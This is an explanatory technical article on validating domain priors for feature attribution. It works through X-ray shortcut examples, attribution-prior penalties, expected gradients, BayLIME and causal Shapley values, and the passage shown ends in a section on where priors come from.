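# Validating domain-specific priors for feature attribution in high-stakes applications

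## What is a domain prior on feature attribution, and what does validating one mean?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method scores how much each feature of a single input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a loan application, contributed to the model's output. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model. The scores matter most where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or driving, because a model can be accurate on its test data and still rely on the wrong evidence.

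People who work in a high-stakes field usually know something about which evidence should matter. A radiologist knows which part of an X-ray bears on a diagnosis, and a credit officer knows that more debt should not improve an application. A domain prior expresses this knowledge as a statement about which features should matter, how much, or in which direction. Researchers build such priors into models and explanations, then describe the result as validated. "Validated" can refer to at least four claims, which need different evidence.

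### An X-ray classifier for two hospitals

Suppose a developer trains a neural network to score chest X-rays for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using films from two hospitals with very different rates of the condition. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports enlarged hearts in 33.7% of 42,396 films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 2.5% of 112,120 films from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If the developer drew a training set from these films with equal numbers of enlarged and normal hearts, about 84% of the enlarged hearts would come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the normal ones from the NIH. A rule that used only the name of the hospital would then classify about 82% of the films correctly.

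A network does not receive the name of the hospital, but it can work it out. Zech and colleagues trained one to do exactly that, and on films outside its training set it recognised 99.95% of those from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right. The token was far from the only cue. The network's last layer divides a film into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH films an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (A region in the last layer also draws on pixels beyond its own borders, so the cues may be less local than the number suggests.)

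The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. Shortcuts can fail when a model is used at a new hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that classifiers for another chest disease lost half of their predictive performance on films from new hospitals. Other shortcuts still predict the label at a new hospital but are useless for diagnosing new patients. For example, many films of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to detect tubes may do well wherever doctors treat patients the same way, but miss the untreated patient in the emergency department.

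### What the attribution methods compute

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual formal definition of feature attribution. A model F maps an input x with n features to a score. An attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of evidence, and for images it is often a black picture. Dozens of methods define how to calculate these contributions, and knowing five of them is enough to follow most work on priors.

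The input gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it fails where the model's output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. If x were the size of the heart, the score would depend only on heart size, yet the gradient would attribute none of the score to it.

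Integrated gradients, the method that the same paper introduces, repair this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example with a baseline of 0, the heart now receives the full attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this to models in a framework called SHAP, and proves that only one solution in a broad class of additive explanations has a certain set of desirable properties. Computing exact values for d features takes 2^d evaluations, so in practice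 software estimates them.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs near the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions. Grad-CAM uses the internals of a convolutional network, the common type for images. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map, which is then stretched over the image.

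These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns everything to x₂, since only x₂ has changed. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. Disagreement is also large in practice. The same survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Describing a model's attribution without specifying the method and baseline therefore means little.

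### Where the prior comes in

For the X-ray classifier, a prior might concern location (the evidence lies in the heart and the chest walls beside it, not in the corners of the film), direction (a wider heart should raise the score), or amount (the heart should receive most of the attribution).

A developer can apply the prior during training, usually by adding a penalty that grows when attribution falls outside the permitted region. A prior used this way is called an attribution prior. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, for example, penalised input gradients on features that annotators had marked as irrelevant.

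A prior can also enter after training, when the explanation is computed. For example, someone might replace the black baseline with an average normal film, so that the attribution compares the patient's heart with a normal one instead of a black image. This choice still draws on domain knowledge, but it does not change any of the classifier's predictions. It may improve the explanation or only make it more agreeable to a radiologist, and it cannot repair a classifier that depends on the token.

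### Four claims behind one word

When somebody reports a validated prior, the claim may be any of these:

1. The prior is true of the domain. The heart and the chest walls carry the evidence for an enlarged heart, and the corner of the film carries none.
2. The attribution is faithful to the model. The pixels with high scores are the pixels on which the network's output depends.
3. The model's behaviour follows the prior. Erasing the token leaves the score where it was, and a larger heart raises it.
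4. The model does better because of the prior. It makes fewer errors in its intended use, and it would not have improved as much without this particular prior.

A toy network shows how a prior can be true and an attribution faithful while the network's behaviour violates the prior. Let h be 1 if the heart is enlarged and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if Mount Sinai's token is in the corner and 0 if not. The network computes 0.2h + 0.7t and reports an enlarged heart when the score is above 0.5. It therefore reports one exactly when the token is present, which is right about 82% of the time on the training set described earlier. For an enlarged heart at Mount Sinai the score is 0.9, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero attribute 0.2 to the heart and 0.7 to the token. This attribution is faithful because the network does rely mostly on the token. The prior is also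 true, but the network violates it, since erasing the token lowers the score to 0.2 and reverses the decision.

Now suppose the attribution method is at fault. The network with the flat function from the previous section uses only the size of the heart, so its behaviour follows the prior. But a map of input gradients would leave the heart blank for a patient at x = 2, and a developer who judged the network by that map would reject a good model.

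A model can also obey a false prior. Radiologists commonly judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A mask that fits tightly around the heart excludes the chest walls, which are needed to measure the chest's width. A network could learn to use only the area inside the mask, and a faithful attribution could confirm that it does, but the network would be worse at judging enlargement as a result.

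The most awkward case for work on priors is one where the first three claims hold but the benefit is missing. If the token in the toy network is replaced with s, a trace of Mount Sinai's image processing that is visible in the pixels of the heart, the score becomes 0.2h + 0.7s. All of the attribution falls on the heart, as the prior requires, and the attribution is faithful. The decisions on the training films are the same as before. At a third hospital, whose films have no such trace, the highest possible score is 0.2 and the network misses every enlarged heart. The prior restricted only location, and the shortcut was in the permitted location. This case is plausible because many regions of a film revealed the hospital in the experiment by Zech and colleagues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays Classification* reports a similar outcome,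 in which models still learned cues specific to the data source after the researchers had cropped the films to the lungs.

A model can also improve without the expected change in its attributions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that, in diagnosing enlarged hearts, better accuracy after a change in the mix of hospitals did not reliably come with attributions closer to the mask. A penalty may help for reasons unrelated to its content, for instance because any additional constraint makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data. Testing the "because" in the fourth claim therefore requires a comparison with a meaningless prior.

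### Two kinds of ground truth

The phrase "ground truth" has two meanings here, which causes much of the confusion between these claims. Domain ground truth is the set of features that carry information about the outcome, and model ground truth is the set of features that the trained model uses. In the first toy network, the domain ground truth is the heart, and the model ground truth is mostly the token. Whether a prior is true depends only on the domain ground truth, while whether an attribution is faithful depends only on the model ground truth. A faithful attribution of a bad model should therefore disagree with the domain.

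The literature draws a parallel distinction between an explanation's plausibility, which is its agreement with what people expect, and its fidelity, or faithfulness, which is its agreement with what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads people to trust it when they shouldn't.

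Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test fidelity. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

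A radiologist's mask records an expert's expectation, so agreement between an attribution and the mask is plausibility by definition. Viviano and colleagues define good attribution as strong agreement with an expert's mask, which makes theirs a definition of plausibility. Such agreement cannot show that the attribution is faithful, and it is even weaker evidence after training with an attribution prior, because the training procedure rewarded it. The mask is still useful because it expresses the prior being tested, and a tester can use it to choose which parts of the film to alter to see whether the network's behaviour follows that prior.

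A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies comparison with a ground truth uniquely defined by the data-generating process as a measure of fidelity, and comparison with human annotation as a measure of plausibility. This rule is useful, but it holds only if the model has learned the intended solution. A designer who generates artificial data knows the domain ground truth, but if two features predict the label equally well, the network may use either, and knowing how the data was generated isn't enough to determine which.

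The DFKI catalogue explicitly assumes that accurate predictions imply alignment with the intended evidence. That assumption can fail badly for chest X-rays. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. The pooled figure was probably higher because the network adjusted its scores to each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

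Fidelity has no settled measure either. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They called for grading faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers assess it with proxies that make different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

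### Scores for the overlap with a mask

Most experiments still report how well an attribution overlaps with a mask, because overlap is easy to compute. Three scores are common.

Importance mass is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the mask covers 20 of them, and those 20 hold 60% of the attribution. That is three times the 20% they would hold under a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same score. The average pixel inside the mask holds 3% of the attribution, six times the 0.5% held by the average pixel outside. How to interpret the 60% depends on the mask's size, since with a mask of 80 pixels it would be less than the uniform share. Attributions can also be negative, and positive and negative values cancel in a sum, so researchers have to state whether they used absolute values or only the positive ones.

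Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two regions as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. To turn an attribution map into a region, Viviano and colleagues keep as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains. If the mask has 20 pixels and 12 of the top 20 fall inside it, the union has 28 pixels and the IoU is 12/28, or 0.43. In a 100-pixel image, 20 pixels chosen at random would hit the mask 4 times on average, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.11.

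The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each image, which counts as a hit if it lies inside the mask and a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits over many images. Random pointing would hit this mask 20% of the time.

The three scores can disagree on the same map. If each of the 20 pixels in the mask holds 3% of the attribution, one pixel on the metal token holds 10%, and the other 79 pixels share the remaining 30% evenly, the importance mass is 60%, as before. The top 20 pixels are the token pixel and 19 pixels of the mask, so the IoU is 19/21, or 0.90. The pointing game is a miss because the most important pixel is on the token. A researcher who reported only the excellent IoU could miss that the classifier may depend on the hospital.

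A low overlap score can reflect a fault in the prior, the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf it sits on. The leaf may really contribute to the prediction, in which case a box around the butterfly was too narrow a prior. They turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of distinguished the model's errors from the attribution method's. A high score is also ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey note that if the attribution reproduces the annotation instead of reflecting the model, the overlap can be perfect even when the model relies on something outside the box.

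## How is domain knowledge built into attributions?

To train a network under an attribution prior, a developer adds a penalty to the function that training minimises:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of [ L(θ; X, y) + λ Ω(Φ(θ, X)) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, X and y are the training inputs and labels, and L is the ordinary task loss. Φ(θ, X) is a table of attributions with one row per training example and one column per feature. Ω turns that table into a single number that grows as the attributions depart from the prior, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the task loss. Both Ω and Φ must be differentiable because training uses gradients.

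*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this general form and the term "attribution prior". The penalty acts as a prior in the Bayesian sense. Minimising the task loss usually amounts to maximising the probability of the labels given the network. Adding λΩ to the loss multiplies that probability by exp(−λΩ), so training amounts to finding the most probable network given the labels, assuming that networks with attributions Φ have a prior probability proportional to exp(−λΩ(Φ)). With λ = 2, a network whose penalty is higher by 1 is about 7.4 times less probable before the labels are considered, but it can still end up more probable if it fits them much better. An attribution prior therefore discourages a very predictive shortcut but doesn't guarantee that the network will drop it.

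### From irrelevant features to relations between features

The simplest penalty needs only a list of what to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used

Ω = Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and Aₙ_d is 1 if an annotator marked feature d of that example as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty pushes the gradient towards zero on the marked features and leaves the rest alone. They considered the opposite, forcing gradients to be large on relevant features, and decided against it. Gradients on relevant features should be small for an easy case far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be elsewhere. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features from the inputs, because an annotator's marks may be imprecise.

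Developers usually choose settings like λ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favors networks that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are roughly equal.

The main demonstration by Ross and colleagues, Decoy MNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square encodes the digit, and in the test pictures it is random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, while the same architecture reached 96% on a test without squares. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant in every training picture, test accuracy returned to the level reached without squares. On a simpler artificial problem, where two rules predicted the label equally well, they could switch the network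 from one rule to the other by annotating about 5% of the examples, or 0.2% if every training batch included some annotated ones.

A developer who knows how much a feature should matter can set a target for its attribution. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used the squared distance

Ω = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the attribution of word i, computed by integrated gradients, and tᵢ is its target. They trained a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia discussions and gave words for identity groups a target of 0. All other words carried no penalty. Before the change, the classifier assigned "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Afterwards the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on the original data rose slightly, from 0.955 to 0.958, whereas replacing the identity words with a placeholder lowered it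 to 0.939.

For small training sets, Liu and Avci instead gave known toxic words a target of 1, and they report better performance. But this target can conflict with completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between two outputs. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. If a comment contains two toxic words and both meet their target, the other words must together contribute −1 or less. Targets can also come from another model instead of a person. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common procedure in which developers train one model, compute its integrated gradients and use them as targets for the next. This can pass on the first model's biases.

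Often an expert cannot give a target for any single feature but does know how features relate to each other. Erion and colleagues wrote three penalties for this situation. The smoothness penalty for images adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

Ω_pixel = Σ_ℓ Σᵢ,ⱼ ( |φ^ℓᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φ^ℓᵢ,ⱼ| + |φ^ℓᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φ^ℓᵢ,ⱼ| )

where φ^ℓᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j of image ℓ. A row of three pixels with attributions 0, 3, 0 costs 6, and a row with 1, 1, 1 costs nothing. In Bayesian terms, the differences follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The penalty has a loophole, since a network could lower it by shrinking every attribution without changing a prediction. Erion and colleagues closed it by dividing each map by its standard deviation first.

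Pixels have neighbours on a grid, while genes have neighbours in a network of known interactions. For the graph penalty, let φ̄ᵢ be the average absolute attribution of gene i over the whole data set, and let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between genes i and j. Counting each pair once,

Ω_graph = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀLφ̄

where L, the graph Laplacian, has each gene's total connection strength on its diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Two genes with a connection of strength 1 and attributions of 0.6 and 0.2 cost 0.4² = 0.16. On gene data from leukaemia patients, this penalty improved predictions of how tumour cells respond to drugs.

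The sparsity penalty favours networks that rely on few features:

Ω_sparse = − Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ) = −2G(φ̄)

Here p is the number of features and G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four features, G is 0 if all have the same attribution and 0.75 if one has all of it. An L1 penalty, which sums absolute values, is a more familiar way to get sparsity, but it can favour the less sparse network. A weight of w on one feature gives a penalty of w, while a weight of w/(2p) on each of p features gives a penalty of only w/2. The Gini coefficient depends on how the attribution is divided among the features, not on its total.

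### Why a gradient penalty can miss a shortcut

All of these penalties need an attribution method, and the choice matters a great deal. Consider again the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), this time with x as the brightness of the hospital's token: 0 if it is absent and 2 if it is present. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient penalty on this film is also 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give

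(2 − 0) × ∫₀¹ f′(2α) dα = 2 × ½ = 1

because the slope is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards. A squared penalty on this attribution would be 1. Erasing the token lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the network does rely on it completely, and the gradient penalty misses that reliance.

Training can remove the slope of 1 at x = 0, which would otherwise reveal the problem on films without the token, and still leave the shortcut in place. The function min(1, max(0, x − 0.5)) is flat at 0 and 2 and rises only between them, where there are no films. Its gradient penalty is zero on every training example, but erasing the token still changes the output from 1 to 0, and integrated gradients still give 1. In Decoy MNIST the squares had ten different shades, which probably made it harder to keep the shortcut this way than it would be with a token that is simply present or absent.

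Ross and colleagues knew that gradients can be 0 far from the decision boundary. They used log probabilities, which removes one cause (probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change), but flat regions inside the network can still make gradients 0.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the problem but slow down training. Each attribution takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, and the penalty requires new attributions at every training step. Liu and Avci's classifier took 1 minute to train without the penalty. With it, training took 30 minutes using 50 points along the path and 6 minutes using 10.

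The choice of baseline also affects attributions. Integrated gradients multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel always receives zero attribution, even if its blackness matters, as in the empty centre of a handwritten 0.

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues designed for use in training, deal with both difficulties. Start from integrated gradients and average over many baselines x′, drawn from a distribution D, which is normally the training set:

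EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ]

An integral from 0 to 1 is the same thing as an average over an α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two averages can therefore become one:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

To estimate this, the software draws another training example as x′ and a value of α, computes the gradient at the point α sets between the two examples, and multiplies it by their difference. It can repeat this k times and average the results. The exact attributions are still complete, and now sum to F(x) minus the network's average output over D.

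A single draw is very noisy. For the token at x = 2 and a baseline of 0, it gives 2 half the time and 0 the other half, when the right answer is 1. Erion and colleagues nevertheless found that k = 1 can be enough in training, because the noise in each step averages out over thousands of steps, much as it does when networks learn from small batches of data. In an earlier version of the paper, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) explained that with k = 1, every training example serves as a reference over one pass through the data, and each step needs one extra gradient evaluation.

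This argument is not quite complete, because the penalty is usually not a linear function of the attributions. In the token example, the squared penalty on single draws averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 instead of 1, and the extra 1 is the variance of the draws. This variance does little harm when the target is zero, since a network that ignores the token has zero attribution and zero variance. A smoothness penalty is less straightforward, because two pixels with equal attributions can differ in every noisy estimate. The support for k = 1 is therefore mostly experimental. On synthetic data with two correlated features, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients with k = 1 removed a network's dependence on one of them more effectively than gradients or integrated gradients did, and that a larger k required more gradient evaluations overall. They used k = 1 for their image experiments, but k =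 10 for the gene data and k = 100 for the mortality data described below.

### The image and mortality experiments of 2021

Erion and colleagues tested the smoothness penalty on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They added random noise to the test pictures to imitate a change between training and use. At high noise levels, the CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty were more than twice as accurate as those without it. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not produce this gain. On clean pictures, the penalty reduced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85.

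The size of that drop in accuracy depended partly on how Erion and colleagues chose λ. They picked the value that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was, in their words, "modest but significant". Because they used test accuracy to select λ, the figures for clean images are also somewhat less trustworthy than figures from untouched data would be. The trade would make sense for a hospital only if noise of this kind were the main danger. A hospital's token is a different sort of problem, because a smooth attribution map can still highlight the wrong part of a film.

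The mortality experiment is closer to a high-stakes use. Erion and colleagues used a US health survey of about 13,000 people, with 35 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to predict who would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on only 100 patients, tuned it on another 100 and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random draws. The sparsity penalty gave a higher average AUC than no penalty, an L1 penalty on the weights, a related penalty on groups of weights, or an L1 penalty on gradients (P < 10⁻⁴ for each comparison). A Gini penalty on gradients made the networks sparser, but they predicted no better than those trained with the standard penalties on weights.

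Two hundred repetitions make it unlikely that a lucky sample of 100 patients produced the result. But the repetitions are not independent studies, because all the draws came from the same survey and nearly the same people appeared in every test set. The P-values therefore apply to training on small samples of this population and provide little evidence about patients elsewhere. It is also a stretch to call sparsity domain knowledge. The penalty reflects a belief that a few measurements are enough, but it does not favor the right measurements over the wrong ones.

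### Learning the prior from descriptions of the features

With 12,000 genes, nobody can write down how much each should matter. There may still be useful facts about each gene, for instance how often it mutates or whether it regulates other genes. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, call such facts meta-features and train a second, small network to turn them into a prior. If M is the table of meta-features, f the main network and g the small one, they minimise

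(1/n) Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖Φ(θ_f, x) − g(M)‖₁

over both networks together. The term g(M) contains a predicted importance for each gene, and the penalty is the total absolute difference between those predictions and the attributions of f. Training alternates between a step that improves f and a step that improves g. An expert supplies the meta-features but does not need to know how they relate to importance.

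The method worked well on an artificial task with two informative features and up to 1,000 noise features. This task was fairly easy because the meta-features were each feature's mean and standard deviation, which differ between the informative features and the noise. The medical results are less clear. In predicting a marker of Alzheimer's disease from 1,742 gene samples, the mean squared error was 0.78 for an ordinary network, 0.67 with the learned prior and 0.82 when random noise replaced the meta-features. In predicting how leukaemia samples from 217 patients responded to one drug, the corresponding errors were 0.94, 0.79 and 0.92.

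The design usefully compares the real meta-features with noise, and the real ones did better in both tasks. But Weinberger and colleagues used only five splits of the data, and the standard errors were large, at 0.13 for the best Alzheimer's result and 0.15 for the ordinary network. A plain L1 penalty on the weights reached 0.74 and 0.84. The results are encouraging, but they leave doubt about how much the prior adds to ordinary regularisation.

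Learning the prior also introduces circularity, because the small network g learns from the attributions of f. If f relies on a shortcut and the genes involved have similar meta-features, g can learn to assign those genes high importance. The small size of g limits this (in the Alzheimer's task it had one hidden layer of four units), but agreement between f and g at the end of training is still weak evidence for either, because they were trained to agree. The penalty also gives a gene the same target in every patient. This is a strong assumption, and Weinberger and colleagues accept that it would not suit images.

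### Priors that change only the explanation

The remaining methods build domain knowledge into the explanation of an already trained model. When such an explanation agrees with the prior, the agreement may come from the prior itself, so it is weaker evidence about the model than the same agreement from an explanation computed without the prior.

Domain knowledge most commonly enters attributions through the choice of baseline. Erion and colleagues suggest explaining an 80-year-old's risk of death relative to other 80-year-olds, so that age does not trivially rank first. Suppose a model's score is 0.01 × age, plus 0.2 if the patient has diabetes. An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 1.0. Relative to a population with an average age of 50, in which 10% have diabetes, age receives an attribution of 0.30 and diabetes 0.18. Relative to other 80-year-olds, of whom 20% have diabetes, age receives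 0 and diabetes 0.16. Both explanations are correct, and the second may be more useful to a doctor, but it does not mean that the model ignores age.

Grouping features is another way to use domain knowledge. A single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so LIME usually works on superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that it switches on and off together. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues found that LIME showed the importance of the main body of the digit better than gradients did, because it removed larger chunks of the image. However, grouping lowers the resolution of the explanation. If one patch contains both the token and part of the shoulder, the explanation cannot separate them.

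Grouping features can also change their total attribution. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of one third, so x₁ and x₂ together receive two thirds. If an analyst treats x₁ and x₂ as one feature, the pair receives one half. A prior that the pair should receive most of the attribution no longer holds after grouping, even though the model is the same.

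Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, add an explicit Bayesian prior to LIME. LIME alters the input at random, so its explanations can differ from run to run, and BayLIME steadies them by mixing in a prior guess. In the simplest case, with one feature, the coefficient is

(s·μ + m·β) / (s + m)

where μ is the prior guess, β is LIME's own estimate, s is the strength of the prior expressed as a number of samples, and m is the effective number of new samples. When m is small the prior dominates, and as m grows its influence fades.

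A bad prior can hide a network's reliance on the token t, as with the toy network 0.2h + 0.7t, which relies mainly on it. If the prior guess is 0.9 for the heart and 0 for the token, with s = 200 and m = 100, applying the formula to each feature separately gives 0.67 for the heart and 0.23 for the token. The explanation now looks like a radiologist's, but erasing the token still lowers the score by 0.7. The explanation would look that way on every run, so a gain in consistency alone proves little. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

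Zhao and colleagues also say that a good prior should reflect how the model behaves, and they consider it cheating to choose one because the result looks good to users. Their own priors came from explanations of similar cases, from Grad-CAM, and from a tool that searches networks for backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a network to react to. In the backdoor test, where the true pattern was known, adding the tool's rough guess raised the average IoU from 0.385 to 0.406 for one attacked network and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. The gains are small, but they are gains in fidelity. A prior about anatomy describes the domain rather than the model, so by Zhao and colleagues' standard it does not belong in BayLIME.

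Causal knowledge raises a subtler version of the same issue. Ordinary Shapley values use every order of the features, but in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then placed age, sex, race and native country ahead of features such as education, occupation and marital status. For the same network, sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. The network's predictions drew on marital status, occupation and working hours, which vary with sex, and placing sex before them attributed that variation to sex.

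*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes how the method fills in the missing features. It uses the values they would have if someone set the known features to their given values, rather than the values they usually have when the known features take those values. For example, suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 10 rentals per degree above average. Summer adds 8 degrees on average, and today is a summer day 10 degrees above average, so the model predicts 100 extra rentals. Shapley values that treat the features as independent assign all 100 to temperature. The causal version assigns 40 to the season and 60 to temperature. If the season must also come first, it receives 80 and temperature 20.

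The model does not use the season, so only the first answer correctly describes its computation. The others describe the model together with a theory of the weather. A user may want this, for instance when asking whether sex affects lending decisions through other variables. But a causal explanation cannot show that a model uses a feature directly, so someone checking for a shortcut should also look at the ordinary values.

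The result also depends on a causal theory that the data may be unable to confirm. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce identical distributions of the features. If obesity causes sleep apnoea, causal Shapley values can give obesity credit even when the model uses only apnoea. If a genetic predisposition causes both, they give obesity none, whereas the asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues still gives it some. Declaring a causal order can change the asymmetric values even when the first feature has no effect on the second. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, both features have a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. Declaring that x₁ comes before x₂ changes the values to 0 and ½. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user must supply the causal order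 and, for causal Shapley values, state which groups of features share a hidden common cause.

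## Where do priors come from, and how can a prior be wrong?

Every method in the previous section starts from a prior that somebody has written down. If that prior is wrong, training pushes the model towards the mistake. The common sources of priors differ in how hard they are to use and how much they cover, and each has its own typical error.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
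| Expert masks and boxes | High, because a specialist marks each image; a box takes less work than an outline | Only the marked images | Boxes include irrelevant areas; tight outlines leave out context |
| Crowdsourced word importance | Under a dollar per text in the example below | Tasks that lay people understand | Workers disagree, and the instructions influence how much they mark |
| Eye tracking | Equipment, then little extra work per image | Whatever experts look at during recording | People also look at things to rule them out |
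| Physical theory, such as a calculated map of stress in a metal part | One calculation per case | Fields with reliable equations | The equations assume simplified conditions |
| Knowledge graphs, such as known interactions between genes | Low if a graph already exists | Uneven, with more links for well-studied items | A missing link may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Expected signs of effects | Very low | Features with a meaningful direction, so not pixels | The sign can reverse once other features are known |
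| Language models | Computing time | Text, and features with descriptive names | Common associations may not fit the task |

Expected signs take little work to specify because one statement, such as "more debt should not improve a credit application", covers every applicant, whereas each image needs its own mask. But a wrong sign also does more harm than a bad mask, since it affects every decision rather than one training example.

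### Marks made by people

Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines because a box needs only two corners, while an outline has to follow the edge of an object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tested how few boxes are enough to guide a classifier of everyday photographs. With boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the training set, the share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Using fewer boxes lowers annotation costs, but it also means that a few careless boxes could have a large effect.

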